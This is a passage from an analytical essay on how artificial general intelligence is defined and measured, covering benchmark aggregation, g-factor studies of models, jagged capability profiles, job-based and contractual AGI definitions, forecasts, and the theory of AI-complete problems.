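Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combines these options using a standard formula:

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

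Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$ and $n$ is the number of domains. Setting $p$ to 1 gives the ordinary average and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, while the geometric mean is the limit as $p$ approaches 0. The lower $p$ is, the less a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another. Fourati averages the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%, against ordinary averages of 27% and 58%. (The first version of the Hendrycks paper gave GPT-5 one more point.)

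A single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using a thousandth would have given about 31%, and a billionth about 8%. GPT-5's performance gives no reason to prefer one of these replacements over another, so the overall figure of 24% is also somewhat arbitrary.

Fourati also argues that 24% is realistic because GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because the two percentages measure different things and scores on that benchmark rose above 90% within about a year. Fourati's hypothetical GPT-5, whose memory storage has improved from 0% to 30%, is more useful. Its ordinary average is only three points higher, while its geometric mean rises to about 55%. If memory really is holding the whole system back, the geometric mean gives developers a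 better idea of what to work on.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) is stricter still. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and scores a system on each family by its worst result. The system reaches a given level only if every score meets the threshold for its family, so a high score on one test can't make up for a low score on another.

Averages and weakest-link scores both treat the ten domains alike, so neither can show that some abilities matter more than others. Someone deaf from birth would score close to zero in auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. A zero for memory storage is much more damaging, because almost any long piece of work depends on remembering what happened earlier. To distinguish these cases, we would need to know which tasks each ability is needed for.

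### Do a model's abilities rise together?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the rest. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed this in 1904, and later researchers have found the same pattern in many populations. Spearman proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explains it. Statisticians estimate *g* using the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people, typically 40–60%.

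Psychologists still disagree about why human scores correlate. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy, and others have identified it with the speed or efficiency of the brain. But scores could also correlate without a single cause. Each test may draw on many small mental processes, some of which other tests also use. Or abilities may help each other grow, as when good readers pick up more facts. On either of these last two views, *g* is a useful summary of a person's scores but doesn't explain them.

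In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied the same method to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. The data covered 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores were missing. The main analysis used the 19 models that had scores on all five core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. One factor captured 90% of the variation between these models' scores.

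Some of that is progress. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, just as ten-year-olds outscore five-year-olds, so a sample of mixed ages will show strong correlations between tests. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the general factor still captured 77%. A much larger study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, put it at 66% across 591 models. They concluded that the factor reflected achievement, meaning accumulated knowledge, more than intelligence, which is similar to Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence.

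The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is weaker. The general factor captured 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies specialising, for example by training models to reason at length or to write code. But each group contained only seven models. Scores on some benchmarks were also nearing the maximum, which can weaken correlations by itself because it leaves less variation to measure. The figure was even lower for later models, at 64%, but that group contained only four, and Krakauer's own tests don't confirm a second factor in any period.

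Krakauer also reports that most of the correlations left after subtracting the general factor are negative, and takes this as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. Much of this pattern comes from the subtraction itself. The general factor gave nearly equal weight to all five benchmarks, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this forces the average remaining correlation to about −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

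Model scores seem to rise together, perhaps more tightly than human ones, although the two sets of tests are too different for an exact comparison. But a single model can still be much weaker in some areas than in others. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 on mathematics and 5, 10 and 15 on drawing. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, yet every model is far worse at drawing. The method also can't detect an ability that all the models lack, because a score that never varies can't correlate with anything. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero on memory storage.

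### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Someone who can hear eight digits and repeat them backwards will probably do fairly well on other mental tests, so psychologists can learn a lot from this short exercise. A simple program can reverse a million digits, but we can't infer from that what else it can do. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many human tests might lack this validity for machines.

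Models have had mixed results on tests of whether they understand other people's beliefs. Bakshi (2026) reports in *What General Intelligence Requires* that Strachan and colleagues found GPT-4 models matched or beat people on most standard tests of this ability, while Shapira and colleagues found that models' performance dropped substantially when researchers reworded the questions. The two results are compatible. A child who passes the standard version of such a test can normally cope with a reworded one, so researchers may never have needed to check this in children, but they do need to check it in models.

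Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest rewording as a remedy. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later proposal from Google DeepMind, adds that testers should keep the questions private and measure each ability with tasks in several formats. A model that still does well under these conditions probably has the ability, at least when the test is a task we want done anyway. For example, a system that accurately transcribes speech from many speakers in noisy rooms can recognise speech, however it does so.

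This reply doesn't help with tests that matter only because of what they predict in people. Hendrycks and colleagues award points for reaction time and for drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Hardly anyone needs a machine for either, and nobody has shown that a machine's reaction time predicts its other abilities. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of mental faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and suggest measuring it separately. They also concede that researchers still have to show how scores on any of the listed faculties relate to real work.

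Researchers also disagree about whether tests should let a model use tools and other workarounds for missing abilities. A model that can't store memories may manage by rereading a very long record of earlier conversations, and one that gets facts wrong may look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a false impression of generality. Rereading everything takes a lot of computation, they say, and fails on jobs that last for days or weeks. Krakauer takes the opposite view and compares testing a model without its tools to testing an educated person without letting them write. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, but give the human participants the same tools. They admit that this can change what a test measures, since a history quiz with internet access tests searching.

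If AGI is defined by what a system can do, as in the DeepMind principles, then a notebook that works should count as memory. The argument from Hendrycks and colleagues still matters, but as a prediction that the notebook will fail on long jobs. Testers could check this prediction directly by setting jobs that last for weeks.

### Profiles instead of totals

Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list only partly overlaps with the ten domains in the earlier scheme by Hendrycks and colleagues. It has no separate categories for mathematics or general knowledge, and it adds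 one for metacognition.

Their procedure has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of private tasks for each faculty, and an independent party checks the results. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system beats in each faculty, and publish the ten percentages as a profile with no overall total. This improves on the 2025 scores, which had no human sample. But Burnell and colleagues have not yet published a profile of any model, and they say good tests are still lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

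Researchers call a model's profile of abilities "jagged" when it is far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. For each task, the measure subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of human scores, which describes how widely they vary. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of these results, which for two tasks is half the distance between them, or 1.50 here. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, improved much more on the puzzles than on the mathematics, and the index fell to 0.91.

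Two tasks are enough to illustrate the method but not to describe a model. The results also depend on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics average came from competition entrants, whom the paper treats as experts, and a comparison with ordinary adults would have made both models look more jagged. A low index isn't necessarily a good sign, since a system that is equally bad at everything scores zero.

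Jaggedness matters to users because they usually know how good a model is overall, but not how good it is at what they are about to ask. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) represents a model's knowledge as scattered points along a line, and the model has to estimate what lies between them. A question at a random position is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one because wide gaps take up more of the line, so users meet more errors than the average gap would suggest. Adding more points improves the average, but some gaps remain wider than others.

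People have gaps too, but they can often work around them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of a student who puts off studying, gets a D midway through the term and then works twice as hard. It argues that AI systems lack much of this ability to monitor and correct themselves, and that this is one reason their failures are so hard to predict. If so, metacognition deserves more weight than one faculty in ten, because it affects how much damage weaknesses in the other faculties do.

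Burnell and colleagues say a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real-world settings. Few people would meet that standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are correlated, however, so the proportion is higher. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, which corresponds to a *g* that captures 55% of the variation, it would be about one in eleven.

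## Can AGI be defined by the work it does, and who decides when the line is crossed?

Researchers still don't know how well a machine's scores on mental tests predict what it can do in a job. We could avoid this problem by defining AGI in terms of jobs. OpenAI's 2018 charter does this, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition appeals because people who disagree about the nature of intelligence can still agree that it would matter if machines could do most of the work people do for a living. But every part of the definition is open to interpretation.

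### The charter definition, phrase by phrase

It is unclear how much supervision "highly autonomous" allows. An AI agent might work alone for a day to write a program, but need an engineer to choose the task and check the result. People would disagree about whether to call that agent highly autonomous or a good tool.

The plural "systems" in the definition also matters, because on a literal reading ten thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one job, would together count as AGI. When VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's board would decide whether the company had attained AGI, it quoted a definition that had changed to the singular, "a highly autonomous system", which excludes such a collection.

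"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans, or whether the machine must be better, faster or cheaper. A machine that drafts slightly worse contracts for a hundredth of the price might take most of the lawyers' business without being better at law. People also change the standard when they restate it. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's definition as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. That version is easier to meet because matching humans is enough and physical work no longer counts. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares similar statements from other companies. Google DeepMind requires a machine to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, while Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote that people often take AGI to mean matching humans at all tasks. A system that could do any office job but couldn't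 control a robot might meet Google DeepMind's standard but would fail the one Suleyman described.

The hardest phrase to interpret is "most economically valuable work". Imagine an economy with 100 workers. Sixty of them clean or build for $30,000 a year, and forty work at desks for $90,000. A machine that outperforms every desk worker but can't do physical work can do 40% of the jobs, which account for 67% of the wages. Whether that is "most" work depends on whether we count jobs or wages. Counting wages also gives no weight to raising one's own children, because nobody pays for it.

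What counts as valuable work also changes as machines take it over. Suppose the machine now does all the desk work for almost nothing, and the forty desk workers retrain as cleaners and builders. People are now paid only for work the machine can't do. Its abilities haven't changed, but it has gone from outperforming people at two-thirds of paid work to outperforming them at none. Something similar happened in farming, which once employed most people. Machines now do most of that work in rich countries, but nobody considers them intelligent for it.

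Forecasters can deal with this by fixing the list of jobs at a particular date. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* mentions one common threshold, the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not employers choose to do so. It also makes the more basic objection that economic value is not a mental property. A self-service checkout can replace a cashier because it is cheap, without having anything like the cashier's abilities. This objection remains strong against a large collection of narrow machines, but it is weaker against a single machine that could replace nearly everyone, because it is hard to see how one system could do thousands of different jobs without being able to learn and reason.

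### How wording moves forecasts

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The results appeared in 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median forecast was 2047 for when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another question asked about every occupation instead of every task, a milestone the survey called "full automation of labor", and the median forecast was 2116.

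Most of the 69-year gap seems to come from how people react to the words "task" and "occupation". Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be about the same. But "task" may bring to mind something short and well defined, while "occupation" brings to mind everything a surgeon does in a year. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute the later date for occupations to the need for businesses to deploy the machines. However, the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases.

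Sarma and colleagues note that how researchers ask the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. In this survey, people's answers implied later dates when they were asked how likely the milestone was by a given year than when they were asked what year it would reach a given probability.

These forecasts are best read as a record of what researchers thought in 2023. They were unstable even then, since the same questions had produced medians of 2060 and 2164 a year earlier. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published far earlier dates in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. According to the update, all its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update gave a 35–65% chance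 that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

The two sets of dates are not directly comparable. Grace and colleagues asked a broad sample of researchers, while the AI Futures Project is a handful of people known for expecting fast progress. The survey also required machines to be cheaper than people at every task. Still, the AI Futures Project had about three more years of evidence in November 2026. The survey's respondents had not ruled out such an early date, since their combined forecast gave the 2047 milestone a 10% chance by 2027. Wording doesn't explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same definition and data.

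### Testing machines on jobs

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the "employment test" in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). It requires machines to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and measures progress by the fraction they can do acceptably. Nilsson knew that engineers could raise this fraction by building a separate system for each job, and argued that they should instead build one general system that people could teach to do any of them. Requiring a single system would prevent a collection of narrow programs from passing, but the measure would still depend on how we divide work into jobs and what standard is acceptable.

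Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, prefers what he calls an "Economic Turing Test", which Fletcher and Khan describe. An agent does a job for a trial period, and passes if the employer then decides to hire it without knowing it is a machine. Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, had arrived once machines could pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. In the imaginary economy above, the machine that does only desk work would easily reach this threshold, although most workers have jobs it can't do.

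In January 2026, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" in the newsletter *The Batch*. A judge designs several days of work for a candidate, which is either a machine or a skilled professional with a computer and an internet connection. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the skilled human. Because the judge chooses the work, developers can't train a model on a known set of questions, and the test also covers learning on the job. But the test is slow, and success in a call centre would be little evidence of skill in accountancy, so judges would need to try many kinds of work before calling a machine general. A machine with no physical skills could also pass, as it could under Mann's weighting, which favours desk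 work.

The best-known results come from the Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, in fields including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The score is the percentage of projects on which the agent succeeds.

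The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, compared with about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This rise is harder to dismiss than a rise in exam scores because clients had paid for this work. But Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the freelancer on more than half of the projects.

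The index also covers only a small part of what the charter calls economically valuable work. It leaves out physical jobs and projects that depend on talking to the client. Even remote workers do more than complete projects. A freelance architect, for example, also has to find clients, work out what they want and deal with complaints. But the score understates what the models can do in one respect, since an agent gets no credit for a project that is 90% right, although a person could often finish it quickly.

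### What declaring AGI was worth

For several years, the definition of AGI affected how much money Microsoft would make from OpenAI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. VentureBeat later quoted OpenAI as saying that its six-member board would decide when it had attained AGI, and that its licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft would not cover such a system. OpenAI could therefore regain control of its most valuable technology by declaring that it had attained AGI. According to Fortune, Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would do this too early.

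A later agreement apparently made that harder. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by the news site The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to a definition much like the charter's. At the time, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

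The threshold was less precise than it looks, although profit is easier to measure than intelligence. It concerned the ability to generate profits, so the parties might have had to agree on a forecast. Profit also depends on prices and competitors. OpenAI's system might never be able to earn $100 billion if a rival released an equally capable one for free, while a less capable product with no competition might earn it easily. The threshold was a poor definition of general intelligence, but it made sense as a commercial term because it protected investors until they had received their returns.

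In October 2025, the companies agreed on a different procedure. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but that an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Some of Microsoft's rights would now continue after AGI, while others still depended on the panel. The companies replaced these terms six months later, in an agreement that Microsoft (2026) presented as a simplification:

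| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Access to OpenAI's models through other cloud companies | Microsoft's cloud had exclusive rights to the programming interface until AGI | OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company |
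| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |

A panel was a sensible way to stop either company from deciding alone. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies had not disclosed who would sit on it or what criteria it would use. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but it did not publish the definition. Outsiders could therefore neither predict the panel's decisions nor check them.

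Willison concluded from the wording on payments that the April agreement had ended the AGI clause. He is very likely right about the money and the exclusive rights, but the announcement doesn't cover the panel or the research methods, so AGI may still have a minor role. The companies did not explain the change. Possibly neither wanted billions of dollars to depend on a disputed word, and the Reuters commentary *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* had called a contractual dispute almost inevitable. When OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that AGI was here, the remark had no effect on the payments.

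### Who writes, certifies and revises a definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which appeared in June 2026, offers a method for judging whether a definition of AGI could settle a public dispute. It rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether independent testers could agree on the result
- whether the definition requires breadth across different areas
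- whether it is clear about autonomy
- whether it specifies whom or what to compare the machine with
- whether the standard stays comparable over time

The charter definition gets "partial" on all five criteria. The ten-domain definition by Hendrycks and colleagues gets "high" for testing, breadth and comparison, as do Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests.

One researcher chose the definitions and assigned these ratings, and nobody has checked whether other people would give the same ones. Some are debatable. For instance, the "high" for testing given to Hendrycks and colleagues seems generous because they published no fixed set of questions. The framework's second part is more useful because it covers facts that anyone can look up: who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, whether anyone outside can check or appeal, and who can change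 the rules.

| Definition | Who wrote it | Who certifies a pass | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | OpenAI | Nobody specified | OpenAI, with no published procedure |
| Levels of AGI | Researchers mostly at Google DeepMind | Nobody beyond the researchers' own ratings | The researchers, with no published procedure |
| Ten domains | Hendrycks and colleagues, using an older psychological theory | Hendrycks and colleagues, through their own scoring | Hendrycks and colleagues, except for the underlying theory |
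| Microsoft–OpenAI agreement of October 2025 | The two companies | OpenAI declares, the panel verifies | The two companies |

Someone with a stake in the verdict can still write a good definition, and it isn't always clear which verdict they would prefer. A company raising money may want investors to believe that AGI has arrived or is close, but want regulators to believe that it is far away. So it is especially important that someone else certifies the result. The October 2025 agreement was the only one of the four to give that job to an outside body, and the companies could still rewrite the agreement whenever they both wanted to, as they soon did. A government that relied on a company's definition of AGI in a law would have no control over later changes to that definition.

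OpenAI has been able to change how it describes AGI without amending its charter. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. The day before the April agreement, the company published *Our principles* (2026), a new statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) observes that the focus had moved from the safety of a future AGI to the economic and political effects of AI today.

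The right standard also depends on what the definition is for. A contract needs a clear verdict that both sides will accept, and a forecast needs a milestone that people can recognise afterwards. A safety rule should take effect early, even if that causes some false alarms, because a late warning may be useless. One definition is unlikely to serve all three purposes well. For example, a rule meant to prevent cyberattacks would work better if it specified dangerous hacking abilities than if it applied only once a machine outperformed people at most jobs.

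Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, The Decoder reported. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later set a more specific goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but said they would define it when they got there. Such a researcher would be easier to recognise than AGI if they said in advance what it must be able to do.

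## What makes a problem "AI-complete"?

Computer scientists call a problem "AI-complete" if it is so demanding that solving it would amount to building AGI. If we could find one, testing a machine on it would be much simpler than testing it on ten mental faculties or thousands of jobs, which takes a lot of work, and people still argue about which ones to include. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville tried to define the idea mathematically, and in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012) he suggested that any problem shown to be AI-complete would make a good test of human-level intelligence.

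### The analogy with NP-completeness

The term imitates "NP-complete", which comes from the theory of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. As the Weizmann Institute's *Solving complex problems from A to Z* (2018) explains, the class P contains problems that a reasonably fast program can solve, such as multiplying numbers or putting names in alphabetical order. "Reasonably fast" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains problems for which a program can check a proposed answer that quickly, even if finding one takes far longer, such as colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. A program can check a coloured map by looking at each border once, but there are about 7 × 10²³ ways to colour a map of 50 countries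 with three colours.

A reduction turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another. Suppose a program fits exams into three sessions so that no student has two at once. To colour a map with it, we invent an exam for each country and, for each border, a student who takes both countries' exams. We then give each session a colour and colour each country according to its exam's session. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, which makes it one of the hardest problems in NP. A problem that meets the second condition is NP-hard, whether or not it belongs to NP. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give us a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

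In 1971, Stephen Cook identified the first NP-complete problem: deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. He could prove that every problem in NP reduces to this one because each has a program that checks proposed solutions, and a formula can describe that program's steps. Richard Karp used reductions in 1972 to show that 21 well-known problems are NP-complete, and Yampolskiy later wanted to do the same for AI.

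### How the term caught on

Writers usually credit the term to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo and date it to the 1980s. The evidence is thin, and Yampolskiy cites only Wikipedia for this attribution. Erik Mueller used the term in his 1987 doctoral thesis about DAYDREAMER, a program that invented daydreams. He called daydreaming "but one more AI-complete problem" and explained that solving any one of these problems would solve the others. The words "one more" suggest that the term was already familiar.

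The term reached a wider audience in 1991 through the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. Its *AI-complete* entry says that solving such a problem presupposes human-level AI, so the problem is "just too hard". The examples are matching a person at seeing and at understanding and speaking a language. According to the entry, both problems look self-contained, but all attempts so far have failed because the problems seem to need so much context and intelligence. The date attached to "so far" is 1991 in the original text, 1996 in a copy at Cool Jargon of the Day, and 2003 in a later edition, but the claim is the same in all three.

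Stuart Shapiro gave fuller reasons in a 1992 encyclopedia article and a later revision of it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he calls an area AI-complete if solving its central problem is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. He thinks language qualifies because people can put virtually all human knowledge into words and because understanding words takes encyclopedic knowledge. For example, we use our knowledge of baking to infer that "it" probably means the cake in "Anna took the cake out of the oven because it was burning". Shapiro concludes that a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system.

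The first part of this argument is strong, but the conclusion goes too far. Someone can understand a description of heart surgery without being able to operate. The argument works better for tasks that consist entirely of words, since we can ask a system with full command of language to do any of them.

Shapiro's other reasons depend more on how we define each area. Vision is AI-complete "if we take 'interpreting' broadly enough". Explaining why everyone in a photograph is looking up may take general knowledge, but telling a cat from a dog may not. Shapiro considers representing knowledge and reasoning with it to be together necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Problem solving qualifies because any area of AI consists of problems to solve, and learning qualifies because we could send the ultimate learning machine to school. Robotics qualifies because an intelligent robot has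 to cope with new circumstances, which requires learning and problem solving. These claims are plausible partly because Shapiro defines the areas to include nearly everything that intelligence involves.

The Alignment Forum's *AI-complete* page notes that people mostly use the term to convey how difficult a problem is, despite attempts at a formal definition. They often use "AI-hard" to mean the same thing. In the formal definitions, an AI-hard problem is at least as hard as an AI-complete one and may be beyond human ability.

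### Hardness by agreement

An early attempt to make the idea precise came from computer security. In November 1999, the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) uses this episode to explain why websites need tests that most people can pass and current programs can't. Yahoo was already using one of the researchers' tests, which asked people to read a distorted word before opening an email account.

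"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" defines an AI problem by a set of questions, the probability that each will come up, and the correct answer to each. Some fraction of people must be able to answer with at least a certain accuracy. The problem is "hard" for a given accuracy and time limit if no current program achieves that accuracy in that time and the AI community agrees that such a program would be hard to find. For reading distorted words, the standard might be 90% accuracy within ten seconds.

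A CAPTCHA is a test based on a hard AI problem. Its designers must show that any program that passes the test often enough could be used to solve the underlying problem. This is a reduction, as in the timetable example. Sometimes the reduction is almost trivial. For example, a program that passes Yahoo's test can already read distorted words.

Yampolskiy comments that, on this definition, a problem is hard if researchers say it is. This is slightly unfair, because the definition also requires that current programs fail to solve it. Von Ahn and colleagues also had a good reason to rely on agreement. They could not prove that no program would ever pass a test that people can pass, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is such a program. Cryptographers similarly rely on a shared belief that nobody can factor certain very large numbers in a reasonable time.

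But "hard" here means only that nobody has solved the problem yet. A problem stops being hard once someone publishes a good enough program, unlike an NP-hard problem, which stays NP-hard even if someone solves it. The definition also doesn't imply that solving one hard AI problem would help with any other, so it doesn't identify a hardest problem and has no equivalent of completeness. Von Ahn and colleagues did not claim otherwise, and warned readers not to examine the definition "with a philosophical eye".

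### Counting human and machine effort separately

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, proposed comparing problems by including a person in the computation. Their "human-assisted Turing machine" is a standard model of a computer that can also ask a human questions and use the answers. Computer scientists call this kind of helper an oracle, because the theory ignores how it finds its answers. Shahaf and Amir measure the effort a task requires separately for the human and the machine.

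Even for a simple task, the amount of human effort a machine needs depends on what we assume about the human. Suppose a machine takes the Turing test by secretly forwarding the judge's 20 messages to a person. If the person remembers the conversation, they read 20 messages. If they forget everything after each reply, the machine has to resend the whole conversation each time, so they read 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 messages. They write 20 replies in both cases, so the effort differs only if we count reading.

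Yampolskiy reports that Shahaf and Amir describe several such oracles. The simplest always answers correctly and takes the same time over every question. Others take longer over longer questions, are right only with a certain probability, or do better when paid. Real systems already used people in this way. Amazon's Mechanical Turk pays people small sums to do tasks that programs can't, and the cheque-cashing service Cyphermint had staff compare a customer's photograph with an earlier one. *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation* (Crouser, Hescott and Chang, 2014) later used a similar model to compare well-known systems that combine people and computers.

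This approach can be used to measure progress. Without letter-recognition software, someone digitising a printed book has to type all of it. If a program can group identical letter shapes, a person only has to name each shape once, so a book ten times as long takes hardly any more human effort. A perfect program would need no human effort.

According to a University of Illinois description of the project, Amir also hoped to relate the fundamental problems of AI to each other. But we can learn little about the abilities a task involves from how much human effort it requires. With the simplest oracle, reading a smudged letter and writing a good sonnet each take one question. Accounting for the time a task takes helps, but two tasks that each take a person an hour may still have nothing else in common.

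### Yampolskiy's human oracle

Yampolskiy used the oracle to define a class of problems, as the checking program does for NP. The oracle takes in a string of text or data and returns another string. In the main version, "HumanBest", it combines all human minds, so it can do any mental task that at least one person can do. Computers may help only by converting data into a form that people can use, for example by playing a video file. The definitions then follow the pattern of NP-completeness:

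- An AI problem is one that the human oracle can solve.
- A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and every AI problem reduces to it in polynomial time.
- A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it in polynomial time. It need not be an AI problem itself.
- A problem is AI-easy if a program can solve it in polynomial time with the help of an oracle for some AI problem.

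Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test. It is an AI problem because people can, by definition, perform like people. Any other AI problem can be reduced to it in almost no time by making the problem one of the judge's questions and using the machine's reply as the solution.

Yampolskiy then reduces the Turing test to question answering. We could pass the test with a perfect question-answering system by turning whatever the judge writes into a question and sending back the system's answer. The system also needs the earlier conversation, because the judge may ask "Why did you say that?" Yampolskiy adds this requirement to exclude systems that answer only isolated questions, such as IBM's Watson, which had done well against human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

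The next reduction is from question answering to speech understanding. Text-to-speech software reads each written question aloud, and a system that understands speech answers it. This works only if "understanding" includes answering. A system that only transcribes speech would turn "What is the capital of Peru?" back into the same written question.

Programming, which Yampolskiy defines as turning a description in ordinary language into a working program, is AI-hard. We could use a perfect programming system to pass the Turing test by asking it, for each message, to write a program that replies as an average person would. But programming is not AI-complete, because some programming tasks are beyond the human oracle. Yampolskiy's example was writing a program that passes the Turing test, which nobody was known to be able to do in 2012. LLMs have since passed versions of the test, so we now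 need a different example. The oracle's abilities grow as people learn, so a problem can become AI-complete even if the problem itself stays the same.

Yampolskiy argues that chess is not AI-complete because a starting position can hold only a limited amount of information. There are very roughly 10⁴⁵ legal positions, enough to encode about 19 characters of text, which is too few for most questions. This argument is incomplete because a reduction can consult the chess program many times, so it could spread a long question over many positions. The more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how to choose positions so that the best moves encode the answer to a question about, say, medieval history.

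### How much do the reductions prove?

All of these results depend on the first reduction, which has a serious flaw. The human oracle can diagnose a rare cattle disease because some vet can. But to pass the Turing test, a machine only has to be indistinguishable from one person, and most people would say they didn't know what was wrong with the cow. Turing's imaginary witness declines to write a sonnet and gets a sum wrong. A machine could therefore pass the test and still answer "I don't know" to many AI problems. If it answered every question as well as the best human expert, the judge would soon realize it was a machine.

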